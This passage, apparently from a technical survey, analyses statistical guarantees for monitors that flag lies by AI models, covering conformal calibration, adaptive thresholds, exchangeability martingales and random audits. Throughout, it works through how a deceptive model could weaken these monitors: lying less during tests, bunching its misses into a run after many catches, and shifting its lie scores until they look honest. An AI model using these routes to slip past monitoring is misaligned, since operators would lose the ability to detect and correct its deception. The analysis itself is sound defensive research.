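*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) also covers altered training data. The method divides the data into parts, builds a prediction set from each, and keeps the labels that enough of the sets contain. For a 1% target, each part needs 99 calibration cases plus the number that the adversary may have altered, so that it remains useful after the alterations. With ten parts and five altered cases, the calibration data would need to contain at least 1,040 lies.

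These methods assume that someone altered a limited part of an originally clean calibration set. A model that recognizes tests can affect every case as the operator collects it, with no limit on how much the scores change. It can also lie less often in tests. Each missing lie counts as an alteration, so with 999 lies in the calibration set and a 1% target, these methods could allow for a few missing ones. But if the model tells only one lie in tests for every ten it would tell in use, about 9,000 are missing, and the only valid threshold flags everything.

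## Guarantees over a stream of decisions

Every bound so far depends on how the lies in use relate to the lies in the calibration set. Online conformal methods don't depend on that relationship. They adjust the threshold as labelled outcomes arrive, and limit the share of errors over a long sequence rather than the probability of an error on the next case. The limit holds for any sequence, even one that an adversary chooses after seeing every threshold. These methods require the operator to find out afterward which cases were lies.

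### Moving the threshold after each labelled lie

Most of this work builds on adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. For a bound on misses, the method replaces the fixed α in k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ with a level α_t that changes after each labelled lie:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the monitor missed the t-th lie and 0 if it caught it, and γ is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005. With that step and a 5% target, each miss lowers the level by 0.00475 and each catch raises it by 0.00025. Lowering the level lowers the threshold, so the monitor flags more. It flags everything if the level falls below 0 and nothing if the level rises above 1.

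The bound follows from simple bookkeeping:

1. No update changes the level by more than γ. Once the level is below zero, the monitor can't miss, so the level rises again. It therefore never falls below −γ, and by the same reasoning it never exceeds 1 + γ.
2. Adding up T updates gives α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses).
3. Rearranging, the average miss rate differs from α by (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT). Since step 1 limits α_{T+1}, this difference is at most (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT) in either direction.

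The argument doesn't use probability, so the bound holds however the model picks its lies. With a step of 0.005, 10,000 lies and a starting level of 5%, the last expression is 0.955/50, or 1.9 percentage points. The published bound therefore allows an average miss rate of up to 6.9%.

This bound is looser than necessary for a monitor that starts at a level of 5%. The 1.9 points are how far the average could fall below the target. The average can exceed the target by much less, because the level can drop only from 0.05 to −0.005, which allows at most 0.055/0.005 = 11 extra misses, or 511 in total. An average near 7% would require a starting level near 1, where the monitor flags almost nothing.

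T counts labelled lies, not exchanges. With only 100 of them, 11 extra misses would still raise the limit to 16%.

### What an average leaves open

The model can choose which lies make up the permitted 5%. Nineteen caught lies raise the level by exactly as much as one miss lowers it, so the bound holds even if the 19 are trivial and the missed one is serious. A run of 3,800 catches also raises the level from 0.05 to 1, after which the monitor could miss about 210 lies in a row while the average miss rate stays near 5%.

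An operator can limit this credit by capping the level at 0.05. By the same proof, any run of consecutive lies then has at most 11 misses beyond the 5% target, wherever it starts. However, the monitor may flag more than necessary.

Even so, a single miss may matter more than the average. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes this point about long-run guarantees, which can permit an omission before anyone has the resources to correct it. Online conformal risk control replaces the count of errors with a loss, so an operator could give serious lies more weight, but it still bounds only the average loss.

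An algorithm can also meet the target without looking at the data. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes one that outputs the largest possible set most of the time and the smallest possible set otherwise. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a similar method as a baseline, which has perfect long-run coverage but makes useless predictions. A deception monitor allowed to miss 5% of lies would meet its target this way if it flagged everything until 19 lies had passed, then flagged nothing until the twentieth had.

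Adaptive conformal inference can end up behaving similarly. Suppose the monitor in the running example, where the means are 4 apart, has 999 calibration lies. If deceptive scores fall by 1, the level has to drop to about 0.4%, which takes about nine extra misses, and the method works as intended. If they fall by 2, the right level is about 0.013%, which is too low to resolve with 999 examples. The monitor then switches between flagging everything and using one of the lowest calibration scores as its threshold. By a rough calculation, it flags everything about two-thirds of the time and raises false alarms on around 70% of honest cases. A fixed threshold of 0.355 would give the same miss rate with false alarms on only 36% of honest cases.

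Adjusting the threshold directly, instead of a level tied to old scores, avoids that problem but not the swings. Angelopoulos and colleagues report that with a constant step, the probability of an error keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 1, even when the cases are independent draws from one distribution. If the steps shrink over time, the probability settles down in that setting. But if they shrink in proportion to t^(−0.6), the step at the 10,000th label is 1/250 of its original size, so the threshold barely moves if the model changes late.

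For a deception monitor, the least realistic requirement is that the operator learns the true label after each decision. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock volatility, which anyone can calculate the next day, and on county vote totals from the 2020 US election. There is no comparable record of a model's lies. If the operator investigates only flagged cases, every labelled lie is one that the monitor caught. The level then rises after each label and never falls, so the monitor becomes steadily more lenient. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) allows for true labels that are revealed only when the prediction set contains them, but its method still requires knowing each time whether the set did, and the operator doesn't find this out when a lie goes unflagged.

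### Smaller sets and selective reporting

*Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (Srinivas, 2025) studies how short, and therefore how informative, prediction intervals can be under such a guarantee. Each interval should contain a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the target is to cover half the numbers, and those in the first half of the sequence all lie below 0.01. The later numbers either spread over the whole range or all fall below 0.0001. An algorithm that covers the early numbers uses intervals that are far too long if the later numbers shrink. An algorithm that waits needs very long intervals if they spread out. Either algorithm can end up with intervals dozens of times longer than the shortest fixed interval that would have covered half the numbers.

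Srinivas proves that on arbitrary sequences, an algorithm can keep its intervals within a fixed multiple of the best length only by making several times more errors than the target allows. On exchangeable data, an algorithm can come close to both the best length and the target error rate. No single algorithm is best in both settings, so one that protects against an adversary performs worse than necessary when the data are exchangeable.

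Principato and Stoltz (2025) soften this conclusion in *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability*. They treat prediction as a repeated game in which the learner chooses an error level and an opponent chooses the outcome. Their strategy meets the coverage target against any opponent and produces shorter intervals when the opponent's play is restricted, even if the restriction isn't known in advance. A model with only a few ways of responding to a probe might be such an opponent, but the strategy still requires the outcome of every round.

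When a monitor reports only some cases, a bound on errors over all cases can again allow a much higher error rate among the reported ones. *Online selective conformal inference* (Humbert, Gazin and colleagues, 2025) updates the threshold only after a reported case. Its bound on the average error among reported cases has the same form as before, with the number of reported cases in place of T. For scores between 0 and 1 and a constant step of 0.005, the bound allows the average error to exceed the target by up to 2 percentage points after 10,000 reported cases and 20 points after 1,000.

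Their method can also get stuck when reporting depends on the threshold. If the threshold passes its upper limit, the method reports nothing, receives no feedback and never updates the threshold again. A monitor that flags everything it can't clear would flag everything from then on. Humbert and colleagues prove that any such method carries this risk if it bounds errors on arbitrary sequences and still gives nontrivial predictions. They recommend restarting with updated settings.

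### Testing exchangeability as the data arrive

An operator can also keep the ordinary threshold and run a test that raises an alarm when exchangeability seems to fail. The test gives the t-th score a p-value p_t, which is its rank from the bottom among the first t scores, divided by t. If the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, all t ranks are equally likely, as before. The p-values are also independent of each other, even though each score is reused many times, because p_t depends only on the order of the first t scores and later p-values do not depend on that order.

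The test bets that the new scores will be low. Starting from 1, it multiplies its evidence after each case by

(1 − λp_t) / (1 − λ/2)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Under exchangeability the average factor is at most 1, as in a fair or unfavorable game. Such a product is called an exchangeability martingale (strictly, a supermartingale). By a result called Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the test runs and however often the operator checks it.

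Suppose the operator starts with a large pool of calibration lies, sets λ to 0.9 and bets on each new labelled lie. If scores have already fallen by 1 in the running example, the evidence typically reaches 100 after about 15 lies. If the fall comes after 100 ordinary lies, the evidence has by then shrunk to less than a millionth, and recovery takes about 64 lies. The lower scores also join the pool, so they begin to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) discusses a remedy that compares every score with a fixed reference set and subtracts a penalty for error in estimating the reference distribution.

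The test can run on unlabelled traffic too, but rare lies barely affect it. If 0.1% of exchanges contain lies and their scores fall by 1, the share of all traffic above the 2.355 threshold drops by only 0.02 percentage points. Detecting that drop at three standard deviations would take about two million exchanges, and the monitor would have missed about 500 lies by then.

### SCOPE's running product of evidence

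SCOPE, Li and colleagues' gate for rejecting requests outside a service's scope, includes a simpler test that uses only the gate's flags. The test checks whether the gate flags requests in a stream more often than a baseline rate. Before the stream begins, the operator chooses an alternative flag rate. Each flag multiplies the evidence by the alternative flag rate divided by the baseline flag rate, and each pass multiplies it by the alternative pass rate divided by the baseline pass rate.

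With a baseline of 5% and an alternative of 50%, a flag multiplies the evidence by 10 and a pass multiplies it by 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. The evidence tends to grow only if the gate flags more than about 22% of the stream. At 20%, four times the baseline, it tends to shrink. Li and colleagues used an alternative of 30% by default and required the evidence to reach 100. The table shows how the choice of alternative affects the test for a 5% baseline.

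| Assumed alternative | Factor for a flag | Factor for a pass | Flag rate needed for growth | Typical cases to reach 100 at a 25% flag rate | At a 10% flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.53 | 22% | 49 | tends to shrink |
| 30% | 6 | 0.74 | 15% | 21 | tends to shrink |
| 10% | 2 | 0.95 | 7% | 35 | 220 |

A deception monitor needs a test that counts misses instead of flags. If a model's lies start to score lower, the gate flags fewer cases, so a test for extra flags won't detect the change. To count misses, the operator would have to run the product on labelled lies. With an alternative of 30%, a miss rate of 26% would then typically produce evidence of 100 after about 19 lies.

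Ville's inequality applies to SCOPE only if the flag rate for legitimate requests, given everything seen so far, never exceeds the baseline. Li and colleagues use the gate's bound on false rejections as the baseline, but that bound holds only on average over calibration sets, and the whole stream uses one threshold from one calibration set. With 99 calibration requests and a 5% target, the baseline is 6%. By the binomial calculation used earlier for misses, about 29% of calibration sets give a threshold whose true flag rate is above 6%, and 5% give one whose rate is above 9%.

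The null hypothesis is then false even though nothing has changed since calibration. At a true rate of 9% with the default alternative of 30%, the limit on the probability of a false certificate rises from 1% to about 6%. Li and colleagues' check is too small to settle how often this happens. On further requests from the calibration source, the test issued certificates for 2% of streams, above the nominal limit of 1%, but the uncertainty was as large as the result.

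Estimating the baseline separately fixes this. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) uses one set of benign responses to choose its thresholds and a second, independent set to estimate how often benign responses cross them. An operator could also set the baseline to the upper end of a confidence interval, which in the example would raise it from 6% to 9% and slow the test down. The exfiltration test assumes that its calibration responses come from a period when the server was known to be benign. An operator can't easily establish such a period for a model that may behave differently when tested.

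A certificate also doesn't show whether a change matters. Li and colleagues reworded legitimate banking requests without changing their intent. The linear gate flagged 13% of the reworded requests, and the test issued certificates for 40% of the streams.

### Changes that leave no trace in the scores

If two streams of scores have the same joint distribution, any test that uses only the scores raises an alarm equally often on both. Suppose 0.1% of exchanges contain lies, and an update to the model gives those lies the same distribution of scores as honest statements. The scores are then distributed as they would be if the model had stopped lying, so no betting strategy based on them can distinguish the two cases.

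Testing the activations directly would catch some changes that a single score misses. Dong, Bresson and Boström (2025), in *Detect Adversarial Examples with Exchangeability Martingale*, used a neural network's internal representations to detect manipulated images in a sequence. The same approach on a language model would also react to new topics and users, and it would still miss any change that leaves the chosen features the same. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) shows that such features can be learned deliberately. It trains an encoding under which a shift detector finds nothing unusual, in the hope that stable features will generalize better.

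### Labels from outside the probe

Adaptive conformal inference still limits misses when labels arrive late, but the limit is looser because misses can accumulate while the operator waits for the results. If each label arrives at most D lies late, the limit on extra misses in the 5% example becomes 10 + 0.95D. With a delay of 200 lies, the probe could miss up to 700 lies in 10,000 instead of 511. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a similar bound whose constants grow in proportion to the delay.

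Its method discards labels that arrive too late. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers labels lost because an operator can track only a limited number of pending cases. For a deception monitor, the lies that take longest to expose may well be the ones the probe misses, so dropping them would make the recorded miss rate lower than the true rate. Wrong labels have the same effect. If reviewers mistake half of the missed lies for honest statements, a recorded miss rate of 5% corresponds to a true rate of about 9.5%.

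Random audits avoid the bias toward flagged cases. If the operator reviews a random sample of all exchanges, and the model can't predict which ones will be sampled, the lies in the sample are representative of all the lies the model told in that period, even if it knows the threshold. Because the operator supplies the randomness, this holds even if the model behaves differently than it did at calibration. That is an advantage over every method that relies on old lies, but an audit's result covers only the period sampled.

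Because lies are rare, audits take many reviews. If one exchange in 1,000 contains a lie, an operator who wants to show with 95% confidence that the monitor missed no more than 5% of the lies would have to review about 60,000 random unflagged exchanges and find no lies. Reviewing more cases just below the threshold saves effort, but every unflagged case must have some chance of being selected, or the audit will miss the lies the model hides best.

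In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the algorithm chooses when to ask for a label. If labels can take up to n rounds to arrive, the method runs n copies of the algorithm in rotation. This multiplies the bound on excess loss by the cube root of n, so a maximum delay of 1,000 rounds makes the bound ten times as large.

A second source of evidence can supply labels with less effort. An operator can check a model's claim to have searched the web against the search tool's log, or its claim to have fixed a program by running the program. Suppose such checks expose 80 lies and the probe flagged 72 of them. If a lie's probe score doesn't affect its chance of being exposed, the probe misses about 10% of lies. If lies that pass the checks also tend to score low, the true miss rate is higher, but the operator can't tell this from the 80 exposed lies. To find out, the operator would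 need to audit a random sample of exchanges that passed both the checks and the probe.
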